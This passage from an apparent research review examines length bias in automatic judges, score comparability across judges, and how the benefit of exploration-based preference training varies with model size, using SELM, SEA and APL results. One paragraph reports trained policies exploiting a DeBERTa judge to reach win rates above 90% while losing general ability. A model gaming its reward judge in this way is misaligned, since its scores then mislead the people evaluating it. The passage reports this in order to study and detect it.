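Many automatic judges favour long answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer. In the SELM experiments, one round of ordinary DPO increased the average length of Zephyr's answers from 916 to 1,752 characters. The model's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 9.8 points and its length-controlled win rate by 7.4, so by this measure about a quarter of the raw gain came from length.

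Length explains little of SELM's lead over iterative DPO, because their answers were almost equally long after three rounds.

| Starting model | Length, iterative DPO | Length, SELM | Raw lead, points | Length-controlled lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1,717 | 1,694 | 1.17 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,930 | 1,948 | 2.60 | 1.50 |

The lengths differ by about 1%, yet the correction raises one lead by almost a point and lowers the other by about as much. The choice of score therefore determines which model seems to benefit more from SELM. Asghari and colleagues do not report response lengths, so readers cannot check whether the exploring arm on Gemma gained from writing longer answers than the other arms.

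Length bias also affects newer judges. *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with judges that score responses against written criteria, varied the judge used for training rewards while keeping the data, starting policy and settings the same. A Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, and the trained policy reached its output limit more often. If exploration helps a policy learn more quickly what the labeller rewards, it could also make the policy learn to write longer responses more quickly.

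The same study shows why scores from different papers can be hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge for its main evaluations, was no longer available for the later analyses, so the researchers switched to Sonnet 4.6 and rescored every model in those comparisons, including the reference. Reusing the old reference score would have mixed the effect of training with the effect of a new judge.

Some judges are also easier to exploit than others. Some runs trained against DeBERTa reached win rates above 90% despite losing a lot of general ability. The runs with GPT-5 judges did not collapse, though they used a lower learning rate. A separate test of general ability and a second judge with different training would help detect such exploitation, whichever judge supplied the labels.

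### Does the advantage shrink in larger models?

The trained policies in these experiments range from 774 million parameters, in the GPT-2 runs of Muldrew and colleagues, to about nine billion in the Gemma experiment. Most have between one and eight billion.

Oh and colleagues argue that strong pretraining leaves little for active selection to improve. They compare preference training to style transfer because they think the model already has the knowledge it needs and the labels mainly teach it how to present its answers. If they are right, the advantage of exploration should shrink as models get better.

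Both DeepMind teams expect savings to grow with the number of labels rather than model size. Dwaracherla and colleagues admit that their curves are not conclusive.

Both arguments could be right, because exploration might save less on a larger model with the same number of labels and more on the same model with more labels. A developer who trains a larger model on more labels changes both at once, and the effects may interact. A larger reward model might keep learning from random pairs for longer, which would reduce the label multiple at a given number of labels even if exploration still chose equally good pairs.

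The best evidence on size comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested Pythia policies of three sizes. Only SEA kept its lead over passive collection as the policy grew. SEA's ensemble used the same 0.4-billion-parameter reward model for all three, so the reward model did not have to grow with the policy over this range. But the labeller also stayed at 8 billion parameters, so the largest policy was almost as big as its labeller. This could have affected the results as much as the policy's own ability did.

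Singhal and colleagues later found a similar pattern: SEA was ahead on all three of their policies, and the optimism method COPO was ahead only on the smallest. Those policies differ in model family as well as size.

The gains show no clear trend with model size across the four policies of Oh and colleagues. The next table covers only the combinations in which neither method lost more than 5 points of benchmark accuracy.

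| Policy | Combinations | Combinations in which APL led | APL's average lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 3 | −4.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 1 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0 | −5.5 |

APL did worse than random selection on average with all four policies. The 7-billion-parameter policy was tested with only GPT-5 judges and one dataset, so its average is not strictly comparable with the others. These results are evidence against APL on small modern models, but they provide little evidence about whether its disadvantage grows with size.

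Oh and colleagues leave open what happens at 70 billion parameters and above. Stronger pretraining might reduce the benefit further, but they also note that much larger models could behave differently during preference training. A good test would compare exploration with random selection on several sizes of one modern model family, using the same labeller throughout and a different judge for the scores. It would also need enough labels for scores under random selection to level off at every size. Otherwise, exploration might appear to save fewer labels on the largest model only because random selection was still improving there.
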